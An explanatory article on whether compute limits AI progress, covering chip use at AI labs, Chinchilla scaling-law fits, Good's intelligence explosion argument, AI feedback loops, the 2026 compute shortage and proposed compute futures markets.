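# Compute as the limit on AI progress, and the case for an intelligence explosion

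## Compute, capability and the intelligence explosion argument

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Developers get it by buying specialised chips or renting time on them in data centres. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and AI capabilities rise very fast as a result. The two subjects are connected because AI research needs chips as well as ideas. If the supply of chips limits the speed of research, even a huge number of machine researchers would soon run out of chips to test their ideas. In that case, a government that controlled the chips would also have strong influence over how AI develops. Both conclusions are weaker if chips are only one purchasable input among several.

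### What developers do with their chips

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is a common yardstick for speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists the chip's theoretical top speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or nearly two million billion operations per second. Training GPT-4, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A single H100 running at its theoretical top speed would need more than 300 years to do that many operations, so developers spread a training run over thousands of chips.

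Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model's internal numbers are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same quantity in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the raw model's ability to compress the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Kaplan writes that models learn here, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure these abilities, so two models with equal loss can differ considerably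 in what they can do.

Running a trained model is called inference. Every answer to a customer uses some compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses more.

A developer therefore uses its chips for three things: training the models it will release, research, and inference. In research, people come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests (Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). Research needs both people to supply ideas worth testing and chips to find out which ones work.

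AI developers use a large share of their compute for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes both research and training. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D than OpenAI does. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers.

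The distinction between inference compute and experiment compute becomes less clear once AI does some of the research. An AI agent that writes experiment code inside a company uses inference compute, because it is a running model. It draws on the same stock of chips as the experiments it proposes, so running more agents can leave fewer chips for experiments.

### More chips and better methods

AI progress comes broadly from using more compute and from finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown around 4.5 times a year since 2010, and that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about threefold each year. Both figures are uncertain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute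 is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

Effective compute combines the two sources by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, it trains another with 450 units and a new method that needs a third as much compute for the same result. The old method would have needed 1,350 units to match the new run. Physical compute has therefore grown by a factor of 4.5, algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, and effective compute by a factor of 13.5.

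GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, illustrate what such multiples have meant in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that physical training compute grew about 10,000-fold between them and pretraining algorithms improved perhaps 5- to 50-fold, which together raised effective compute by roughly a hundred thousand to a million times. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that mostly meant nothing, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science, law and history, and could write code. Developers also improve models after pretraining, with better prompting, access to tools and ways of using more inference compute to reason. An informal estimate from Anthropic puts these gains at a further threefold a year, which would bring the total above thirtyfold a year.

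Physical compute alone has become a poor guide to how good a model is. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, though the Claude models are far more capable. However, "most" may include many small models, and the figure doesn't show how much compute the largest ones used.

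*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes in a footnote that compute and algorithms are complementary inputs to training, so nobody can simply project the gains from one over many orders of magnitude while the other stays fixed. Effective compute can wrongly suggest that either could sustain progress alone, because it multiplies the two and so counts a tenfold gain from algorithms the same as a tenfold gain from chips.

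### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and then, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations of the passage often omit.

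Every step in this argument concerns what a machine can think of. Good did not say what resources the design work would consume, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. The dispute over compute is largely about the first question. Good also applied the idea to hardware. In an earlier sketch, he imagined teaching a machine how it was constructed and asking it to design a larger, more economical one.

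Present-day versions replace the single ultraintelligent machine with AI systems that do the work of an AI company's research staff. Part of this has already happened. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) concede in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that how fast progress must be to count as an explosion is a matter of taste. They also distinguish a one-step increase in the pace of progress from continued acceleration, though the word "explosion" tends to cover both. Replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster in one step, but whether it then kept speeding up would depend on how much extra research each further advance demands.

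### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI could help make better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques developers apply after pretraining, and the resulting better AI then improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research now done at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Better chips then make it possible to train better AI and run more copies of it. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and operate the factories, which increases the number of chips.

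The feedback loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements after pretraining take much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of chips is slow. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months, and infer that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build.

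They expect automation to arrive in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect training data by watching their own staff do it. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

A software intelligence explosion is one that the software loop can sustain alone. Eth and Davidson (2025) developed the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, partly to answer sceptics who doubted that AI could build better chips fast enough to sustain an explosion. The pace of chipmaking matters less if AI can become much more capable on existing chips. On this account, dramatically better systems could follow within months of full automation of AI R&D, with computing power fixed.

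That is also why a shortage of compute threatens the software loop most directly. With a fixed stock of chips, only so many experiments can run at the same time, however many ideas the machine researchers have. Eth and Davidson list this as one of two major obstacles, the other being the months that each new generation takes to train. They think plausible workarounds exist for both, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. The two chip loops produce compute, so each turn of either loop would ease a shortage. Their limits are factory time, energy, raw materials and robots. A compute shortage could still delay them indirectly, because the AI available to work on chips would be less capable.

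If an intelligence explosion needed no new chips, Davidson and colleagues expect that whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms would go fastest, most likely in the United States and possibly as a single company. An explosion that depended on better chips would spread power to countries that supply the semiconductor industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that depended on new factories would also give power to states that can expand heavy industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

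### Two positions on compute

There are two broad views of compute in the debate. Few people hold either in its pure form, but stating their premises makes it easier to see which evidence is relevant to which claim. The control view is as follows.

1. Capability follows compute. A developer with more of it builds more capable AI and runs more copies.
2. Nothing else replaces compute. Neither better algorithms nor more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of it.
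3. Governments can control compute, because it depends on physical chips that they can count, track and withhold.
4. Therefore whoever controls compute controls the outcomes of AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known informal statement of the first premise. In a passage that Contrary Research quotes, he recalls that a group inside OpenAI was convinced that if you "pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that scaling compute has driven much of the progress in AI so far. The usual evidence is scaling laws, the measured curves that relate training compute to pretraining loss.

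The commodity view starts from how developers get their chips.

1. Developers obtain compute on a market, where anyone with enough money can buy or rent it.
2. Returns are proportional to spending. Twice the money buys about twice the output, and no sudden jump.
3. Therefore a lead in compute is only a lead in spending. It does not feed on itself, and gives no runaway advantage.
4. Therefore compute is no special lever for a regulator either, any more than electricity is.

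There is a market for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But access requires very large sums. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company plans to spend up to $567 billion, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes intense competition for access. Because buyers must commit such amounts in advance, the market is open only in a limited sense.

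In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, and the two disagreed about how much compute matters. Patel argued that any extra compute helps, since it trains a better model and runs more copies of it, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He added that AI companies in both America and China name compute as their bottleneck. Huang replied that the same reasoning would apply to memory chips or electricity. He said China already had plenty of compute and could make up for older chips by using more of them, because it had energy to spare. He also argued that most advances in AI had come from algorithms.

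That last claim, that algorithms matter most, is not part of the commodity view. If it is true, chip controls are less effective, but the software loop can go further and a runaway advantage becomes easier to imagine. The control view's second premise, that nothing replaces compute, would give a regulator power over AI through chips, but it would also mean that a software explosion stalls on a fixed stock of them. Anyone who fears such an explosion and hopes to prevent it by controlling chips needs this premise to be partly true. Chips must matter enough for controls to work, but not so much that software progress stops without new ones.

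## What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

Economists judge whether an input limits output by asking how much one more unit of it would add if everything else stayed the same. They call this amount the input's marginal product. An input is the binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output and a little more of any other input would not. An input can be essential without being the binding constraint. An office can't run without electricity, for example, but a second power line would not make anyone there work faster.

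Suppose an AI lab has 400 units of research labour, meaning thinking and coding by people or AI, and 100 units of research compute for its experiments. The table shows how much progress it makes under two simple rules.

| Inputs | Progress equals the smaller input | Progress equals the square root of labour × compute |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labour, 100 compute | 100 | 200 |
| Labour doubled to 800 | 100 | 283 |
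| Compute doubled to 200 | 200 | 283 |
| Labour multiplied by 100, to 40,000 | 100 | 2,000 |

If progress equals the smaller input, compute is the binding constraint. Extra labour adds nothing, while extra compute raises progress one for one until the lab has 400 units, when labour becomes the constraint. Under the square-root rule, doubling either input multiplies progress by 1.41, so neither is the sole constraint. One more unit of compute still adds more progress than one more unit of labour, about 1 unit against 0.25, because the lab has four times as much labour. People at such a lab might well call compute their bottleneck even though hiring would still help.

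The last row matters most for an intelligence explosion. If AI multiplied research labour a hundredfold with the same chips, the pace of progress would stay the same under one rule and increase tenfold under the other. Which rule is closer to the truth depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and estimates of that differ.

Inference comes close to a pure case of the smaller-input rule. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats the time a rack of chips needs to answer a batch of users as the time to do the arithmetic or the time to move data out of memory, whichever is longer. For a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, while moving the data takes 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 per user. With 400 users, the arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds and the data movement 1,069, so chips that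 calculated twice as fast would save no time. Above about 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer and faster calculation helps. These figures already assume that engineers keep the chips busy by having them start reading the next users' requests while they wait for data. Engineers have a reason to look for such tricks whenever an input sits idle, so a constraint that binds under today's methods may not bind under next year's.

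### Four claims in one phrase

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that compute limits the best model a lab can build today, the speed of its research, the number of users it can serve, or how capable AI could ever become on a given stock of chips. Any of these can be true while another is false.

A lab may have enough chips for its next model but too few for its customers. Epoch AI measures a lab's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. It calculates that a lab with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. By its median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million at the end of 2025. The size of each lab's largest model therefore depended heavily on how the lab divided its chips. Yet Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits in spring 2026.

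Compute can also limit how fast research goes without limiting what it eventually achieves, or the reverse. If a line of research needs 1,000 experiments, and a lab with more than enough ideas can run 100 a year, doubling its chips would cut the work from ten years to five, but the lab would make the same discoveries either way. Another lab with the same capacity might think of only 50 experiments a year. More chips would not speed up its work, though the number it has might still cap how capable an AI it could eventually build.

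Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. A chatbot company that turns customers away doesn't have enough inference compute to meet demand at the price it charges, but its researchers may still have all the chips they need, unless the company takes chips from them to serve customers.

### What limits the supply of compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Those two rates multiply to about 5.2, so most of the growth came from higher spending rather than better chips. Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year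 since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running, because chips take time to go from sale to use. If that takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

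Compute requires processors, memory and electricity, and more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips. Manufacturers must then join the processors to fast memory in a step called packaging, and eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) names memory and packaging as the growing bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of electricity, including power for cooling and other equipment. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

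Supply can also jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, estimates that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

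### The shortage of 2026

*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by April 2026 several frontier labs thought they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the power, chips and data centres they now needed. In late 2025, many commentators had feared that AI companies were buying far more compute than they would need. Supply problems would have held the labs back even if they had been willing to spend recklessly. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free chips for other work. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes outages at Anthropic and usage limits. It explains that labs misjudge their needs because they often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they lose money if they buy too much.

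In February, Google AI Studio lead Logan Kilpatrick guessed that the gap between compute supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day (PC Gamer, *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*). Even 1% a day would widen the gap almost 38-fold in a year, so the guess can describe a short surge at most. Kilpatrick was also talking about AI's effect on the economy and society. That effect depends on how many people can use AI and is little evidence of the pace of research.

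In Epoch AI's model of inference, demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could have produced some 20 billion output tokens a second in reply to short requests. They could have produced only about 500 million if every request came with a very long text, as requests from AI agents often do. There was probably enough compute for ordinary chat, but possibly not enough for agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agents has since risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold.

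As demand grew, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, but rents began to fall in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collects reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from at least $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. The rent for one widely used chip, the B200, had fallen 9% since early November but was still 48% higher than in late August. Lower rents mean that an extra chip is worth less to the next renter than it was in October, but they don't show that compute has stopped being the binding constraint. The 50,000 chips are also few compared with the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and a lab may return old chips because it has newer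 ones on the way.

### Longer waits for larger projects

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring in, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last, because a lab that has used up the chips for sale must wait for new buildings, and eventually for new factories.

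| A lab's investment in compute | What it requires | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | None |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

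Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the accumulating delays to push this back to about 2035. Such a slowdown would also push back the forecast dates for advanced AI. It would affect research before training, because a lab can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

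The argument is weakest where it assumes that investors wait for results, because they have often paid in advance. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the programme, many arranged before the company's revenue surged. Builders can also finish a data centre in less than the one to two years that Epoch AI gives as typical. The first Colossus data centre took 122 days. Epoch AI concedes that the true delay could be only four months for each tenfold increase.

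So far the labs' spending hasn't slowed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. This is consistent with the argument, because the labs have grown partly by taking over chips that already existed or that other companies had ordered, which they could do without waiting for new chip factories.

### Chips or money

The labs could grow this way because other organizations were using most AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five American labs with the most compute add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the world's working compute if 16 million were in operation, or about half if only 12 million were. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads. With so many chips in use outside the leading labs, the labs' real constraint might seem to be money.

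Anthropic's deal with SpaceX supports that conclusion. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic could buy access to a large amount of compute without anyone making a new chip. The deal also shows that compute was not the binding constraint on SpaceX's own AI research at that price, since SpaceX preferred renting out the chips to using them.

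But money cannot always buy chips quickly. Customers have already reserved much of the world's capacity in long contracts. New capacity needs sites with permits and large power connections, and Anthropic worked with several developers at once because each already controlled some of these sites. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, citing a $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the loan, and most of that debt carried 5.75% interest. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%, so they were willing to take a risk on Anthropic itself but charged more for it.

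Capital became scarcer in the autumn. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports that OpenAI lowered the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. The largest cloud companies still expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI. The Information had made a similar claim when introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Such companies need to borrow heavily to buy chips, so a shortage of capital may affect them before it affects the leading labs. Analysts at Bank of America thought that financially strong companies could still raise plenty of capital.

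Whether money or compute is the binding constraint depends on whose compute is in question and over what period. Within a given week, a lab has a fixed number of chips, and more money would not change that. Over several months, a rich lab can outbid other users, so it is limited by its budget and the price of chips. For the industry as a whole, such bidding only moves chips between companies, and the total depends on factories, memory and power, and on the capital to build more of them. Money and compute are also not separate limits for a lab that spends most of its money on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which about 70% went to compute for research, training and inference.

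This complicates the idea of a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. One lab could acquire more chips over a few months even if the world's stock barely grew. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so in principle it could have expanded its compute about seven- to tenfold using only existing chips. Long contracts would block most of that expansion, but if compute were the binding constraint, even a doubling would speed up research.

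That reserve is shrinking. Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

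## What more compute buys

A lab that doubles its stock of chips can run about twice as many copies of a model it already has. If it uses the extra chips for training instead, its next model will predict text only slightly better, and its test scores may rise by a few points. People call all three returns to compute, but they grow at different rates, and much of the disagreement about compute comes from people looking at different ones.

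### Lower pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls with compute along a power law. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this curve to the results:

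L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness of natural text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training on limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget C a larger model must train on less text. If we substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and choose the N that minimizes the loss, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which with these constants is C^(−0.155). Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88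 times the compute.

Those constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the curve, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. With the new constants, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

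The table applies both sets of constants to the compute budget of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and to larger budgets.

| Training compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 100 times as much | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.77 | 1.86 |
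| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 6% to 8%. The two fits also give different lower limits on the loss. The 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.80 at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, but under the 2024 constants, no amount of compute could bring the loss that low.

Extrapolating this far is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions of large training runs from small ones became less accurate as the gap in compute grew. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly has smaller errors. For the most distant predictions, it cut the error about sixfold in one comparison but hardly at all in another. These curves also describe a fixed training method. Better methods move the whole curve, and in 2026 pretraining loss fell much faster than earlier trends had suggested.

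Even with a fixed amount of compute, a model's performance depends on how the lab divides that compute between model size and data. Chinchilla used as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio barely changes with scale because α and β are nearly equal.

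Labs now often deliberately break the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A lab that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text. The model's loss is higher than the same training compute could have achieved, but each answer takes less compute.

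A small fall in loss can also come with a large change in what a model can do. Under the 2022 formula, a 10,000-fold increase in compute, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, removes about three quarters of the reducible loss, but that figure doesn't show how much more GPT-4 could do.

### Higher capability scores

Indices that combine many benchmarks come closer to what people mean by capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024 and its o3 about 147 in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Training compute has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Capability on this measure has therefore risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about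 20 points for each tenfold increase.

That line does not show how much of the improvement came from compute, because anything that rises by a fixed amount each year will make a straight line against the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially. Over the same years, labs also found better algorithms, did more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, or about 9 for each tenfold increase in training compute. The 20 points are therefore the combined effect of everything the labs did, and compute alone would have added fewer.

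If the relationship holds, its practical meaning is disputed. An anonymous blogger, writing as "just a tourist", explains that under a logarithmic law a lab must multiply its cluster, not just add a rack of chips, for each further unit of intelligence. One reading is that progress will become unaffordable. The same post reports a different reading from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that if intelligence is the logarithm of compute, whoever can use a lot of compute wins big. At 20 points per factor of ten, a lab with ten times its rival's compute would be 20 points ahead, and would need a hundred times its rival's compute to be 40 ahead. Nadella's conclusion follows only if a lead of that size is worth a great deal.

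*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the law to argue that some imagined superintelligences, such as one with an IQ of 3,000, may be physically impossible even for a civilisation that used all the energy of its star. One reply objected that the value of extra intelligence varies by task. For some tasks it grows exponentially, while others are basically impossible below a certain level. Small gains in measured intelligence could therefore still have large effects.

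### More copies and longer reasoning

When running a finished model, though, the amount of work served is proportional to the number of identical chips, as long as the work splits into separate pieces. If one rack of chips can answer 1,000 requests a minute, two identical racks can answer 2,000. When the mix of hardware changes, the work served is no longer proportional to FLOP, because memory and the links between chips also matter. Capacity for AI agents could therefore grow faster than raw computing power.

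A developer can also use inference compute to improve a single answer, by letting the model reason for longer. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* examines OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for elite high school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line against a logarithmic scale of compute, for both training and reasoning, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

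*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger set of results, combining benchmark scores with the prices that companies charged for models between April 2024 and November 2025. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, as earlier studies had found. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If that factor were three, for example, successive tenfold increases would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, then to 96%.

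On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, scores rose about half as fast at a constant cost per test as they did overall, so roughly half of the apparent progress came with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller for AIME and for a software engineering benchmark, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved the models without making each answer more expensive. The best results can be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

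Repeated attempts can sometimes replace a better model. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can check the answer, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a million, the same chance takes 2.3 million attempts. If it never succeeds, more attempts won't help. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes some tasks that earlier models could not do "with any amount of test-time compute", meaning compute spent on reasoning, until more reinforcement learning made them possible. It also accepts that for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, extra inference compute is often a better use of chips than more reinforcement learning.

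### Compute as a commodity

Nobody prominent seems to defend the full commodity view, that returns are strictly proportional to spending. The closest argument about AI itself is Jensen Huang's comparison of chips to memory and electricity. The word "commodity" is more common in finance. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes compute as "this commodity that powers the AI economy". The CFTC is the American regulator of futures, which are contracts that set a price now for a later date.

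CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, planned to launch contracts on 5 October based on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200 (Dina (2026), *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). It did not get regulatory approval in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. By the end of October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for comments, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan (2026), *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

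A commodity in this sense has interchangeable units and a public price. Chips only partly qualify, which is why CME planned a separate contract for each chip model. A thousand chips scattered over many sites can't replace a thousand linked chips for training a large AI model. A futures market would show the price of an hour on a chip, but not what a lab can achieve with it. Exporting countries have also gained power over importers by cutting off oil supplies, even though oil is a commodity.

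The commodity view correctly describes work that divides into many separate tasks that a model can already do, such as translation, customer service and routine coding. A company that uses AI to translate documents, for example, rents chips at the market price, runs as many copies of a model as it has work for, and earns the same amount from each copy. If it doubles its chips, it can translate twice as many documents. A competitor with the same model and budget can do just as well, and a larger company has no advantage except its size.

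Training compute has diminishing returns. By the 2022 formula, doubling it cuts the reducible loss by only about 10%. But a lab trains a model once and can then run many copies, and even a small improvement makes every copy better. A lab running a million copies therefore gains far more from the same improvement than a lab running a thousand, so it can justify training runs that would make no sense for the smaller lab.

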